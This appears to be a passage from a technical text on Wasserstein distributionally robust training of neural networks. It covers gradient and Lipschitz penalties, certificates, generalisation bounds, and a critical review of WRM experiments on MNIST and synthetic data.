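θ_δ ≈ θ\* − δ H⁻¹ ∇θG

In the earlier regression with two examples, both with input 1 and with targets 1 and 3, ERM gives θ = 2 and the formula for a W2 ball gives 2 − δ. The exact solution is 2 − δ/√(1 − δ²) until it reaches zero at δ ≈ 0.89. The two agree to within 0.001 at δ = 0.1, but at δ = 0.8 the formula gives 1.2 and the exact solution is 0.67. Bartl and colleagues also compared the formula with exact square-root Lasso coefficients on 2,000 synthetic observations with ten input variables, and found a close match. A deep network with more parameters than training examples usually has a singular Hessian, in which case the formula does not apply.

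### Does minimising the penalised loss work?

A good approximation of the worst-case loss at each θ doesn't by itself show that minimising the approximation gives a good model. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) linked Wasserstein balls to variation regularisation, a penalty on how strongly the loss varies with the data. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020) write in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations* that the approximation by Gao and colleagues assumes a smooth loss and inputs that can lie anywhere in space, and that Gao and colleagues did not study how the resulting model behaves as the dataset grows.

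Kwon and colleagues assume instead that inputs come from an open, bounded set, which suits images. Their first theorem requires the following:

- The loss is differentiable, and its gradient is Hölder continuous. This means that when the input moves by t, the gradient changes by at most a constant times tᵏ, for some k between 0 and 1.
- The average gradient norm under the true distribution is at least some positive constant.
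- The order p of the ball is greater than 1 + k, and the radius δ shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

The penalised loss then differs from the exact worst-case loss by at most order δ¹⁺ᵏ, with high probability. Lee and Raginsky (2018) had shown that the ordinary loss differs from the worst-case loss by at most order δ. The condition on p rules out k = 1 for the W2 ball, but a smooth loss on a bounded set also satisfies the smoothness condition for every k below 1, so the bound on the error is nearly of order δ², and halving the radius divides it by almost four.

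The second theorem concerns the parameters that minimise the penalised loss. It compares their worst-case loss, over a ball around the true distribution, with the lowest that any permitted parameters achieve. For p = 2 the difference is at most of the order of the largest of

C/√n, 1/(δ√n) and δ¹⁺ᵏ log n

where C measures the size of the class of models. Lee and Raginsky had obtained the first two terms for a minimiser of the exact worst-case loss, which one usually cannot compute. The third is the price of the approximation. A radius that shrinks too quickly makes the second term large, and one that shrinks too slowly makes the third large. With k close to 1 they balance at a radius of about n^(−1/6), ignoring the logarithm, and the bound then falls roughly as n^(−1/3) if C stays fixed.

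At δ = 1/√n the second term no longer shrinks, but the third theorem of Kwon and colleagues bounds the excess in ordinary expected loss by the largest of three terms: 1/√n, δ (once δ is small enough), and the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of models can fit random labels. Since every model's slope is at most L, its worst-case and ordinary losses differ by at most Lδ. With a radius of 1/√n, the excess loss therefore shrinks at the usual rate for ERM, even when we judge the model by its worst-case loss.

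An upper bound cannot show that a loss of accuracy must occur, so the δ in this bound does not support Kwon and colleagues' conclusion that gaining robustness necessarily reduces accuracy. The theorems are also hard to apply in practice, because ReLU networks violate the condition on the gradient, the constants have to hold for every network in the class, and the results concern a global minimiser, which training may not find.

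The same paper extends all three results to data that has been perturbed locally before training. One example is Mixup, a form of data augmentation that trains on weighted averages of pairs of images and of their labels. The Wasserstein ball then surrounds the distribution of mixed examples, so the loss and the gradient penalty both use those examples instead of the originals. Because the perturbations must be local, the theory seems to suit weak mixing, where one image of each pair dominates, better than strong mixing, such as an even blend of two unrelated photographs.

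### Lipschitz regularisation

A loss has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by t never changes the loss by more than Lt. A transport plan with an average distance of δ can then raise the average loss by at most Lδ, so for a W1 ball

worst expected loss ≤ (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ) + δL

W2 and W∞ balls of radius δ lie inside the W1 ball of the same radius, so the bound also holds for them. The bound has no o(δ) term and does not require δ to be small.

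For some losses the bound is exact on W1 balls. With plain distance as the transport cost, the surrogate equals the ordinary loss for any γ ≥ L, because moving a point never raises the loss by more than γ times the distance moved. If the loss far from the data keeps rising in some direction at a rate approaching L, the surrogate is infinite for γ < L. The best γ in the duality theorem is then L, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. Every convex loss with a finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded input space rises this way. For the linear classifier with two classes, L is ‖w‖\*, so training on a W1 ball is logistic regression with the penalty δ‖w‖\*. The adversary approaches the bound by moving a tiny share of the data extremely far away.

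Images have bounded pixel values and network losses are not convex in the input, so for image classifiers the formula is generally only a bound. Bartl and colleagues give an example in which both penalties differ from the true increase in loss. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, all the data sit at 0, and the loss is x². The gradient at 0 is zero, so the gradient penalty is zero, while L = 2 gives a penalty of 2δ. The true increase over a W1 ball is δ, because the adversary can move a fraction δ of the mass to 1. This is why the gradient expansion requires p > 1. Over a W2 ball, the increase is only δ², which agrees with a zero first-order term.

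The two penalties also favor different networks. In the earlier example, a linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 1 gives three images the correct label with probability 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. G is then about 0.64 and L is 1. If all three probabilities were 0.99, G would fall to 0.01 but L would stay at 1. A Lipschitz penalty depends on the steepest slope anywhere, which is NP-hard to compute for a ReLU network, whereas backpropagation gives the gradients at the data directly.

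### Penalty or search?

Minimising the penalty requires the gradient of G with respect to θ, which involves mixed second derivatives in the inputs and parameters. Backpropagating through the calculation of the input gradient provides these. This typically takes a few times as long as an ordinary training step, whereas WRM computes 15 input gradients per update.

A single perturbation step avoids the second derivatives. The algorithm moves each image by δgᵢ/G and then treats the new positions as fixed, which gives a parameter gradient that agrees with that of the penalised loss up to o(δ). In the two-point example, the gradient in θ is 7.575 for the penalised loss and 8.08 for the one-step method, the same as for WRM. Bai, Jiang and colleagues describe a training algorithm for each approach but test neither. Because G depends on the whole training set, their penalty algorithm reuses the value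 of G from the previous pass through the data. Bai, He and colleagues point out that, strictly, G needs to be recalculated after every parameter update, which would take up much of the time saved.

One-step calculations can be much faster than running an attack. Bai, Jiang and colleagues used the expansion to estimate the accuracy of trained networks under attack, and compared the computing time with that of AutoAttack on batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images. For a small residual network, the estimates took 0.52 seconds and AutoAttack took 197 seconds. For the largest network, the estimates took 1.46 seconds and AutoAttack took 2,369 seconds. These timings are for evaluation, so we can't infer from them how much time a penalty would save in training, where it would replace a much shorter attack.

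The faster calculation is less accurate. Bai, Jiang and colleagues found that the linear approximation did not hold for most of the networks at a maximum pixel change of 8/255, a standard test size on CIFAR-10. It underestimated the worst-case loss, and for some networks the supposed lower estimate of accuracy was higher than the accuracy that AutoAttack measured. They suggest replacing the linear estimate with the loss from a multi-step attack. Five steps take about five times as long as the one-step calculation, and fifty steps about fifty times.

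The expansion can fail abruptly for a W2 adversary when the classifier is confident about the images. Suppose every image has a = 0.99 under the linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 1, which puts it about 4.6 from the decision boundary. At δ = 0.1, the expansion and the exact worst-case loss agree at about 0.011. At δ = 1, the expansion gives 0.020, but the exact value is about 0.065. The adversary's best strategy is then to move about 1.2% of the images by roughly 9, far across the boundary, and leave the rest almost where they are. The expansion misses this strategy because it uses only the loss and its gradients at the original images.

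A similar problem arises when a network fits its training data perfectly. If the loss cannot be negative and is zero at an image, its input gradient there is also zero, however steep the loss becomes a short distance away. The first-order penalty then vanishes, and only higher-order terms distinguish a robust network from a fragile one. The theorems of Kwon and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a positive lower limit on the average gradient. Training on the penalty could even encourage the problem by flattening the loss only at the training images. A multi-step search is more likely to expose this.

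ReLU networks add a further complication because their gradients jump at kinks. Bartl and colleagues allow such losses if the data distribution has a density, so that the probability of an input exactly on a kink is zero. Bai, Jiang and colleagues assume only a finite Lipschitz constant, which is not quite enough for a finite dataset. If the loss is max(0, x) and every data point is 0, the worst-case loss rises by δ, but an implementation that sets the slope at the kink to zero, as is common, gives a penalty of zero. Real images rarely lie exactly on a kink, but they may well lie close to one, and then the expansion is reliable only for perturbations too short to reach it.

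## Theory of guarantees: certificates and generalisation

The gradient penalty can underestimate the worst-case loss, so it cannot guarantee robustness. A certificate must be an upper bound on this loss, and to be useful it should also cover data outside the training set. Sinha and colleagues prove such a bound for Wasserstein balls around the true distribution P0.

### A bound for the true distribution

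Suppose the loss always lies between −M and M. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ over the random choice of the n training examples,

sup over P with W_c(P, P0) ≤ ρ of E_P[ℓ(θ; Z)] ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σ φγ(θ; zᵢ) + errₙ(t)

for all parameters θ, radii ρ and penalties γ at once. The first two terms are those of the duality theorem, the budget at the price γ and the average surrogate. The last term, errₙ(t), allows for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative, and t sets the confidence level. With t = 3, the bound fails at most 5% of the time.

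The proof first uses weak duality, which holds for any distribution, to bound the worst-case expected loss around P0 by γρ plus the expected surrogate under P0. It then replaces this expectation with the training average, which adds the error term errₙ to the bound. For each network, only the expected surrogate has to be estimated, which is the same kind of problem as estimating the ordinary expected loss in ERM.

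The bound has to hold for all θ at once because training selects θ using the data. The limit M is restrictive because cross-entropy goes to infinity as the probability of the correct label approaches zero. If pixel values and weights are bounded, M is finite but may be large.

### Why the bound is tightest at the achieved radius

For a fixed network and γ, the bound is the straight line from the duality proof. It touches the worst-case loss around the training data at the achieved radius. In the two-point example with γ = 2, the bound without its statistical term and the worst-case loss compare as follows.

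| Radius ρ | Worst-case loss | Bound with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.27 | 3.03 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| 0.505 (achieved) | 4.04 | 4.04 |
| 1 | 4.90 | 5.03 |
| 2 | 6.29 | 7.03 |

A user can recompute the surrogates with a different γ for a different radius, without retraining. At ρ = 1, changing γ from 2 to 1.57 lowers the bound from 5.03 to the exact value of 4.90. Lowering γ is riskier with a neural network, because γ may fall below the single-peak threshold, and the computed number may then be too small to be an upper bound.

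Certification can be difficult even at the γ used in training, because 2% of MNIST training images failed the concavity test. A strict certificate could assign these images the maximum loss M, but with M = 10 this alone could add 0.2 to the average loss.

The achieved radius is computed from the training images, and new images might move a different distance at the same γ. A second theorem of Sinha and colleagues bounds this difference, assuming bounded inputs, γ > Lzz, and either a transport cost or a loss with bounded slope. With high probability, the average transport cost on the training set differs from its expected value on new data by at most the order of √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. The bound again holds for every θ at once.

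The proof relies on strong concavity. If θ changes a little, each perturbed image moves by at most Lzθ/(γ − Lzz) times that change. Networks with similar parameters therefore perturb images similarly, so it is enough to check a finite collection of networks. The collection must become finer as γ approaches Lzz, but its size affects the bound only logarithmically.

A network that fits its training images with near certainty has a tiny achieved radius, but perturbations could still move new images much further. The theorem rules out a large gap between the two distances when there are many more examples than parameters, which is seldom true of deep networks.

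### How large is the statistical error?

The size of errₙ depends on how many substantially different networks the training could have produced. A covering number measures this. It is the smallest number of loss functions such that every loss function in the class is within a distance u of one of them at every possible input. With d parameters in a bounded region, and a loss that changes by at most L per unit change in θ, the logarithm of this number grows at most like d log(1/u). Sinha and colleagues derive

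errₙ(t) = b₁ √(dK/n) + b₂ K √(t/n), where K = L × (diameter of the region) + M₀

Here M₀ bounds the loss at one reference setting of the parameters, and b₁ and b₂ are numerical constants. The first term accounts for the choice among many networks, and the second for the confidence level.

For a network with a million parameters and 60,000 training images, √(d/n) is about 4.1, before multiplying by b₁ and √K. A classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image. The bound is therefore vacuous for such a network. The factor √K loosens it further, because the later layers of a deep network can amplify a small change to one layer's weights into a large effect.

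Sinha and colleagues concede that covering numbers can be prohibitively large for deep networks and that the bounds may be too weak for security-critical uses. They suggest that bounds based on classification margins could be better. In their experiments, the certificate was almost tight near the achieved radius, but their plots of it omit errₙ. The plots therefore support the duality calculation but not a guarantee for the true distribution.

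### Certificates on a test set, and error rates

Duality applies just as well to a ball around a test set. For any γ and ρ,

worst expected loss around the test set ≤ γρ + average surrogate on the test set

This bound has no statistical term, so the size of the network doesn't weaken it. It holds as long as the surrogate values are correct, and it also limits the average loss under pointwise attacks of Euclidean size √ρ. But it covers only that sample and its assigned labels.

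A bound on the cross-entropy loss also bounds the error rate, which users usually care about more. If a network misclassifies an image, some wrong label has at least as high a probability as the correct one, so the correct label's probability is at most ½ and the loss on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by ln 2, for every distribution in the ball. For instance, a certified loss of 0.07 limits the error rate to about 10%.

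The conversion from loss to error rate overestimates the errors an adversary can cause, unless every misclassified image has a loss of exactly ln 2 (about 0.693) and every other image has a loss of zero. A certified loss above ln 2 gives no information about errors, and certifying an error rate of 1% would require a worst-case loss below 0.007.

The same conversion helps to extend a test-set certificate to new data without covering numbers. Suppose that the network and γ were both fixed before anyone looked at the test set. Cap the loss at ln 2, which leaves every misclassified image with a loss of exactly ln 2. The capped surrogates lie between 0 and ln 2, and they are never larger than the original ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average can stray from its expectation, then gives

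worst error rate around P0 ≤ (γρ + average surrogate on the test set)/ln 2 + √(t/(2n_test))

with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ. For 10,000 test images and t = 3, the last term is 0.012. A test-set certificate of 0.07 would then limit the error rate to 11.3% on any distribution within the ball around P0. What remains difficult is computing the surrogates reliably at a radius large enough to matter.

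### Certificates for single images

A distributional certificate limits how many images can be misclassified but doesn't identify them. A user with one image to classify may need to know whether that prediction is safe.

Randomised smoothing answers this question. In the version of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the label that the network chooses most often. If the network chooses that label with probability at least p > ½, no perturbation shorter than

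σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is about 1.16. The network can have any architecture, including ReLUs, because the argument uses only the noise. The drawback is computation, since p has to be estimated from thousands of noisy copies of each image. The certificate also shows only that the prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can still be wrong.

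Certificates for single images can be combined into a distributional one. Suppose that a classifier gets 2% of images wrong, and that all the others have a certified distance of at least 1. The adversary must move each of those by at least 1 to cross the boundary, so with ρ = 0.05 it can add at most 5 percentage points to the error rate, which makes the worst case at most 7%. A distributional certificate can't be turned back into certificates for single images, however. In a set of 10,000 images, one that fails under the slightest change raises the error rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so the distributional certificate can still be good.

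### Certificates without a search

A Lipschitz bound avoids the inner search entirely, but it assumes that the loss rises at its steepest possible rate over the whole distance. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, replaces this constant rate with a curve. Let Δᵢ(t) be the largest increase in loss that a move of length at most t can cause from example i, and let Δmax(t) be the largest of these over all the examples. For a W_p ball with finite p, the theorem first expresses each rate as a function of u = tᵖ. The increase in the worst expected loss over a ball of radius δ is then at most

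the least concave majorant of Δmax, evaluated at u = δᵖ

The least concave majorant is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the given function. The proof uses Jensen's inequality. Moving mass a distance t raises its loss by at most the curve's value at tᵖ, and the average of these values is at most the curve's value at the average of tᵖ. For a lower bound, Chu computes the largest value of Δᵢ(t)(δ/t)ᵖ over all t ≥ δ for each Δᵢ, then averages the results. An adversary can achieve this increase by moving a fraction (δ/t)ᵖ of each example's mass a distance t, instead of moving all of it a distance δ.

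In the two-point example with δ = 0.711, the bounds place the worst-case loss between 3.70 and 4.66, and the exact value is 4.04. The lower bound equals the loss under a pointwise attack. The upper bound is loose because it treats the loss as if it were as steep at 0.3 as at 3. This looseness matters more for error rates. In the earlier case of four correctly classified images with transport costs of 1, 2, 4 and 9, the exact worst-case error rate at ρ = 1 was 56.25%. Chu's lower bound is 46.5% and the upper bound is 100%, because one image with a low transport cost makes the upper bound treat all four as if they had low transport costs.

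Computing Δmax for a deep network is usually intractable, so Chu bounds each layer's response with a concave function and combines these functions layer by layer. The resulting adversarial score improves on the Lipschitz bound when layers saturate. If the largest change to any input of a sigmoid layer is 10, no output can change by more than 0.987, whereas the Lipschitz bound is 2.5. But for ReLUs, linear layers and cross-entropy, the concave function is a line whose slope is the Lipschitz constant. The bound for an ordinary ReLU classifier is therefore still the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants.

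Chu tested the score on a small tanh network that predicts travel times to the centre of Madrid from map coordinates. During training, the score was well below the Lipschitz bound and fluctuated less than the gradient penalty, which can overestimate or underestimate the true increase in loss. The network has two inputs and two layers of 16 units, so this is a far easier case than image classification.

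### Two meanings of the radius

So far the radius has been an adversary's budget, set by the attacker's strength, so collecting more data gives no reason to reduce it. The radius can also be a margin for sampling error, chosen large enough that the ball around the training data contains the true distribution P0. The worst-case loss over the ball is then at least the true expected loss. This bound holds for every network at once and needs no covering number. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) sorts earlier theory along these lines, into results for a fixed radius, which suit adversarial training, and results for a radius that shrinks as n grows, which suit protection against overfitting.

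A ball that contains P0 must be very large when the inputs have many variables. Divide an m-dimensional unit cube into s⁻ᵐ small cubes of side s. The n training points can occupy at most n of them, so if s is much smaller than n^(−1/m), most are empty. Spreading the training points evenly over the cube therefore moves most of the mass a distance of at least order n^(−1/m), and the radius cannot shrink faster than this as n grows. For m = 784 and n = 60,000, n^(−1/m) is 0.986, barely below its value of 1 for a single training point. If the images filled only a ten-dimensional set, it would be 0.33, which is still large enough to cover visible changes.

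Chu's generalisation bound uses the radius in this second sense. If P0 lies within δ of the training data, the expected loss of any network in the class exceeds its training loss by at most the largest concave certificate in the class, computed for W1. The bound has no explicit factor for width or depth. Chu gives an example with GPT-3's dimensions (96 layers and a width and input dimension of 12,288) and an assumed billion samples. A scaling factor in earlier bounds on the extra complexity of adversarial training is then about 8.13, compared with about 0.998 for n^(−1/m).

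This comparison makes the new bound look better than it is. Both numbers omit constants, and the second is only 0.2% smaller with a billion samples than with one. For a plain feedforward network, the radius must also be multiplied by the product of the layers' weight norms. If each of 96 layers has a norm of 1.1, the product is about 9,400, so the bound still depends on depth even though depth isn't a separate factor.

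Chu also trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images with one-step attacks, varying the width, depth and image size. The gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with width or depth. It was larger for 196-pixel images than for 3,136-pixel images, which Chu regards as consistent with the theory. But n^(−1/m) increases with image size, from 0.965 to 0.998, so this trend is hard to count as support for the bound.

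### Why a much smaller radius can be enough

For a guarantee on the expected loss, it is enough that the worst-case loss over the ball exceeds the true expected loss for each network in the class. This is a much weaker requirement than the ball containing P0.

The expansion for small balls suggests why. A W2 ball of radius δ adds about δG to the training loss, where G is the root mean square of the input gradients. The sampling error of the average loss is about the standard deviation of the loss across examples, divided by √n. If the data distribution is well behaved, a loss with small input gradients cannot vary much between examples. For standard Gaussian inputs, the standard deviation of a smooth loss is at most G in any number of dimensions, so a radius of 2/√n adds at least roughly twice the sampling error, whatever the value of m.

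*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2023) bounds sampling error using the variation of the loss. It shows that with n training samples, a radius of order 1/√n is enough for the robust training loss to be an upper bound on the expected loss with high probability, up to a smaller remainder. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes the remainder under further conditions and extends the result to some shifts between training and test data.

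Their assumptions are hard to check for neural networks. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) therefore allows general transport costs and nonsmooth losses, including those of ReLU networks. The radius must be large enough to cover the sampling error but small enough that the adversary cannot move all the data to where the loss is highest. The rate no longer depends on the number of input variables, but the constants still depend on the complexity of the class of networks, so the difficulty with covering numbers remains for large models.

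A radius of 1/√n is about 0.004 for 60,000 images. Training on perturbations from such a small ball offers little protection against an attacker whose perturbations don't shrink as the dataset grows.

### Guarantees for a fixed adversary

For a fixed budget, Birrell and Shen prove that the lowest achievable worst-case loss on the training data is close to that on the true distribution. If the loss lies between 0 and β, the probability that one exceeds the other by 2Dₙ + s or more is at most exp(−2ns²/β²), where Dₙ depends on covering numbers and shrinks as n grows. They also show that a network which solves the training problem nearly optimally is nearly optimal for the true distribution. Its worst-case loss there exceeds the lowest achievable by at most 4Dₙ + s plus the optimisation error, except with probability exp(−ns²/(2β²)) plus the chance that the optimisation fails.

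None of these terms depends on the radius. The bound by Lee and Raginsky in the previous section contains 1/(δ√n) for W2 balls, so it deteriorates at the small fixed radii typical of adversarial training. Birrell and Shen avoid this through their treatment of the penalty γ, which can take any positive value in the duality theorem. When γ is large enough, the surrogate is almost the same as its limit, so a finite grid only has to cover the smaller values. For a squared-distance cost, this adds about as much complexity as two extra parameters would. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues also covers all γ at once, but they do not discuss this step in their proof.

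The results also apply to costs that are zero up to a distance ε and then rise gradually, such as the soft ball of Bui and colleagues. Pointwise training is a special case in which γ adds no complexity.

Another theorem covers an adversary who can reweight examples as well as move them. The cost of a new distribution is the cheapest combination of an f-divergence for the reweighting and a transport cost for the movement. With KL divergence, the average surrogate in the dual problem becomes

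γ log( (1/n) Σ exp(φγ(θ; zᵢ)/γ) )

which gives more weight to examples with a high surrogate. In the two-point example with γ = 2, it rises from 3.03 to 4.71, and the point at 3 receives 95% of the weight.

The theorem for this adversary applies only to classification, and its probability of failure includes a term exp(−2n(p_y − p₀)²) for each class y, where p_y is the probability of the class and p₀ is a positive constant smaller than every p_y. If one class makes up 0.1% of the data, this term is above 0.88 for n = 60,000 examples, so the guarantee is almost worthless until the dataset is much larger.

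The constants in Dₙ are explicit, so its size is easy to estimate. If the log covering number is about one per parameter over the relevant range, 2Dₙ is about 24β√(d/n), which falls below a tenth of the maximum loss only when there are at least about 58,000 examples per parameter. The bound is therefore uninformative for deep networks even with the radius removed.

### An adversary and sampling error together

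A user may need protection against both attacks at test time and overfitting to a small training set. One could add the radii chosen for each risk and use a single larger ball, but this treats sampling error as if an attacker had chosen it, so the result can be very conservative.

Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) model attacks and sampling error separately in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*. An attacker may move each input by at most ε, and a Wasserstein ball around the training data accounts for sampling error. Training minimises the largest expected loss after the attack over all distributions in this ball. For logistic regression, the strongest attack lowers the score of the correct label by ε‖w‖\*, and the problem becomes a tractable convex program.

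A second dataset, such as synthetic data or data from a related population, can make the training less conservative. If the distance between its distribution and P0 can be estimated, P0 must lie in a ball around the second dataset as well as in the ball around the first. The adversary can then choose only distributions that lie in both balls.

Suppose that all the training data are at 0, all the auxiliary data are at 1.5, and the loss at z is −z. Each dataset has a W1 ball of radius 1 around it. If the adversary is restricted only to the ball around the training data, it can move the mean to −1, for an expected loss of 1. Any distribution in both balls has a mean of at least 0.5, so restricting the adversary to both lowers the worst expected loss to −0.5.

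The gain depends on the second ball's radius. If it is too large, the second ball contains the first and excludes nothing, while if it is too small, the intersection may not contain P0, in which case the guarantee fails. Selvi and colleagues report better results than competing methods on standard datasets, but their convex program relies on the linear score of logistic regression, so it does not carry over to neural networks.

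## Experiments on small networks in the original study

The statistical guarantees are too loose for deep networks, so the case for WRM depends largely on experiments. Sinha and colleagues tested it on classifying points in a plane, classifying MNIST digits, and balancing a pole on a cart.

### Points around a circle

For the synthetic test, Sinha and colleagues drew points from a two-dimensional standard Gaussian and labelled each one by whether its distance from the origin was below or above √2. They then removed every point at a distance between about 1.09 and 1.84, which left an empty ring between the classes. About 70% of the remaining points were in the inner class. The network had hidden layers of 4 and 2 units and fewer than 30 parameters.

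The original study trained a small network with ERM, the fast gradient method and WRM at γ = 2, using both ReLUs and ELUs with each method. The fast gradient method used Euclidean distance, so it moved each training point by ε in the direction of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The study set ε to the square root of WRM's achieved radius.

Any boundary inside the empty ring classifies every point correctly, but some are easier to attack than others. Per unit of distance from the origin, there are about 1.8 times as many points at the ring's inner edge as at its outer edge. An adversary with a small budget would therefore do best to push mostly inner points outwards, so a robust boundary should lie closer to the outer edge.

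With both ELUs and ReLUs, WRM placed the boundary further out than ERM and the fast gradient method, whose boundaries were lopsided. WRM's boundary was close to a circle with ELUs but still uneven with ReLUs. With ELUs, γ = 2 made the inner problem strongly concave over the training data. Sinha and colleagues attribute the unevenness with ReLUs to the lack of such a guarantee.

The shape of a ReLU network's boundary may have another cause. The network is piecewise linear, so its boundary consists of straight segments, and a network with so few units can produce only a few of them. Its boundary could not be a circle even if every inner search succeeded. The ELU results are easier to interpret because all three training methods used a network capable of a round boundary, and only WRM produced one. But WRM took 15 steps per perturbation, while the fast gradient method took one. Without PGD in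 the comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the extra steps.

### The main MNIST comparison

The MNIST network had three convolutional layers, which slide small filters (8×8, 6×6 and 5×5 pixels) across the image. An ELU followed each one, and a fully connected layer then produced the class scores. The average Euclidean norm of a training image is 9.21, and Sinha and colleagues set γ to 0.04 times that, or about 0.37. With this penalty, a search that converges moves an image by about 1.36 times the length of the input gradient at the perturbed image.

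The original study chose this γ without deriving it from a bound on the curvature of the loss. A check of the trained network found the penalised loss strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The convergence theorem requires strong concavity throughout training, and checking the final network gives little evidence about earlier ones.

The experiments compared WRM with ERM, the fast gradient method, an iterated version of it, and PGD training. The three adversarial baselines used Euclidean perturbations, with ε matched to WRM in the same way. All the iterative methods took 15 steps in both training and attacks.

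All five networks classified at least 99% of the clean test images correctly, so training for robustness at these budgets reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. Under PGD attacks, every adversarially trained network had lower error than ERM, and WRM had the lowest, whether the attack limited Euclidean distance (up to about 2.3) or the largest pixel change (up to 0.2). One-step and iterated fast gradient attacks gave the same pattern.

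The result for attacks limited by the largest change to any pixel is more surprising, because WRM was trained only on Euclidean perturbations. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.2 gives a Euclidean distance of 5.6, more than twice the size of the largest Euclidean attack in the test. The other methods were also trained on Euclidean perturbations, so the comparison shows only that WRM's robustness carried over to these attacks better than theirs did.

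Sinha and colleagues also ran WRM's penalised search on the test images and recorded how far it moved them. At the same penalty, the average squared distance differed by orders of magnitude between training methods. It was smallest for WRM at nearly every penalty they tried, which means the WRM network's loss was flattest around the test images. This measure favours WRM, since its training objective reduces the gain from this kind of search. PGD attacks are a more neutral test, because small gradients alone do not protect a network from them.

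Training can also defeat gradient attacks by making the gradient's direction useless without removing the adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking. In one test that bears on this, Sinha and colleagues took an image of an 8 and lowered the attack's penalty until each network misclassified it. The PGD-trained network classified the altered image as a 0, the network trained with the iterated fast gradient method chose 2, and the other three chose 3. The researchers judged that WRM's mistakes on this image and on examples of other digits were reasonable to the human eye, because the perturbation had made each image look like the new digit. The other networks made such mistakes less consistently. If WRM's gradients lead towards real images of other classes, they are probably not masked, but the evidence is a small set of pictures that the researchers judged themselves.

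### The certificate against the measured worst case

To see how tight the certificate is, Sinha and colleagues plotted it alongside the worst-case loss on the test set, for both the synthetic data and MNIST. For the test curve, they ran the inner search on the test images at many penalties. Each penalty gave one point on the curve, with the average transport cost and the average loss at the perturbed images as its coordinates.

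The study reports that the certificate was almost tight near the achieved radius and still bounded the test loss at other radii, but it gives no number for the gap. At the achieved radius, the certificate equals the worst-case loss on the training images, so the near match means that this loss was almost the same on training and test images. The plotted certificate could have fallen below the test curve because it has no statistical error term.

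Both curves come from gradient searches, so the measured curve is a lower bound on the true worst case. The risk that the searches fall short of the maximum is small for the synthetic ELU network, where the concavity condition held over the training data. It is greater for MNIST at large radii, where tracing the test curve requires penalties below the one used in training. The plots show loss, and the study gives no certified error rate.

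### Larger budgets

In a second round on MNIST, Sinha and colleagues halved γ to 0.02 times the average norm, or about 0.18. They extended the attacks to a Euclidean distance of about 3.7 and a largest pixel change of 0.4. The inner problem was not strongly concave for over 10% of the training images, at least five times the earlier share. The differences between the methods were less apparent than in the first round.

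The failed searches may have caused WRM to lose its lead, but the experiment can't establish this. The competing methods' ε rose along with WRM's achieved radius, so they also trained on larger perturbations, which may have helped them more than they helped WRM.

A related test varied γ during training but kept the attack's penalty fixed. When the adversary had a larger budget than the one used in training, performance got worse only gradually. Lowering γ made the networks more robust, but each reduction helped less than the one before. Sinha and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory, since the inner problem becomes hard to solve at small γ. But the same pattern could appear even if the inner problem were solved exactly, because a network that already withstands a fixed attack gains little from training against a stronger one.

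### Rivals trained on the largest pixel change

The three competing methods usually limit the largest pixel change, but the main comparison used Euclidean versions of them. Sinha and colleagues therefore retrained all three with the usual limit, while WRM kept its squared Euclidean cost. They set the limit, ε, by finding the largest pixel change in WRM's perturbation of each training image and averaging these values.

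WRM matched the other methods when trained with the smaller budget. With the larger budget, it had lower error than they did on clean images and under imperceptible attacks in both norms. It did worse than they did under large attacks, especially when the attack limited the largest pixel change.

The way they matched the budgets probably explains part of this. A Euclidean adversary concentrates on a few influential pixels. If it changes 40 pixels by 0.3 each, the largest change is 0.3 and the Euclidean distance is about 1.9. A competing method with ε = 0.3 can change all 784 pixels by that amount, which gives a Euclidean distance of 8.4. Training on such large perturbations would tend to raise the error on clean images and lower it under large attacks.

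The difference in distance measures can't be the whole explanation, because similar trends appeared when WRM also used the largest pixel change as its distance, through the proximal algorithm, and the budgets were matched in that norm.

Sinha and colleagues reply that large attacks of this kind are a poor test, because they can make an image unrecognisable to people, and that a concentrated change to an important region may be a better model of a visible attack. On MNIST, the first objection applies at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn the whole image a uniform grey. At 0.4, the largest budget they tested, a pixel that started at 0 can rise only to 0.4, and one that started at 1 can fall only to 0.6. Since most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, a simple threshold at 0.5 would recover nearly all of the digit, so WRM's poorer results in this range count against it.

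### Choosing γ from a proven bound

Nobody knew before running these MNIST experiments whether γ exceeded the curvature threshold. The same team later derived an upper bound on the curvature from the sizes of the layers' weights, and trained MNIST networks with γ above and below that bound.

The bound was about 2 million for a network trained with ERM. WRM with γ = 10 million satisfied it, but the resulting network still misclassified 96.6% of images under a PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.05, compared with 96.5% for ERM. At γ = 1, far below the bound, the error rate under the same attack was 11.2%. All three networks misclassified 1.5% of clean images. WRM failed at γ = 10 million because each perturbation was one twenty-millionth of the length of the gradient, so it was in effect training on the original images.

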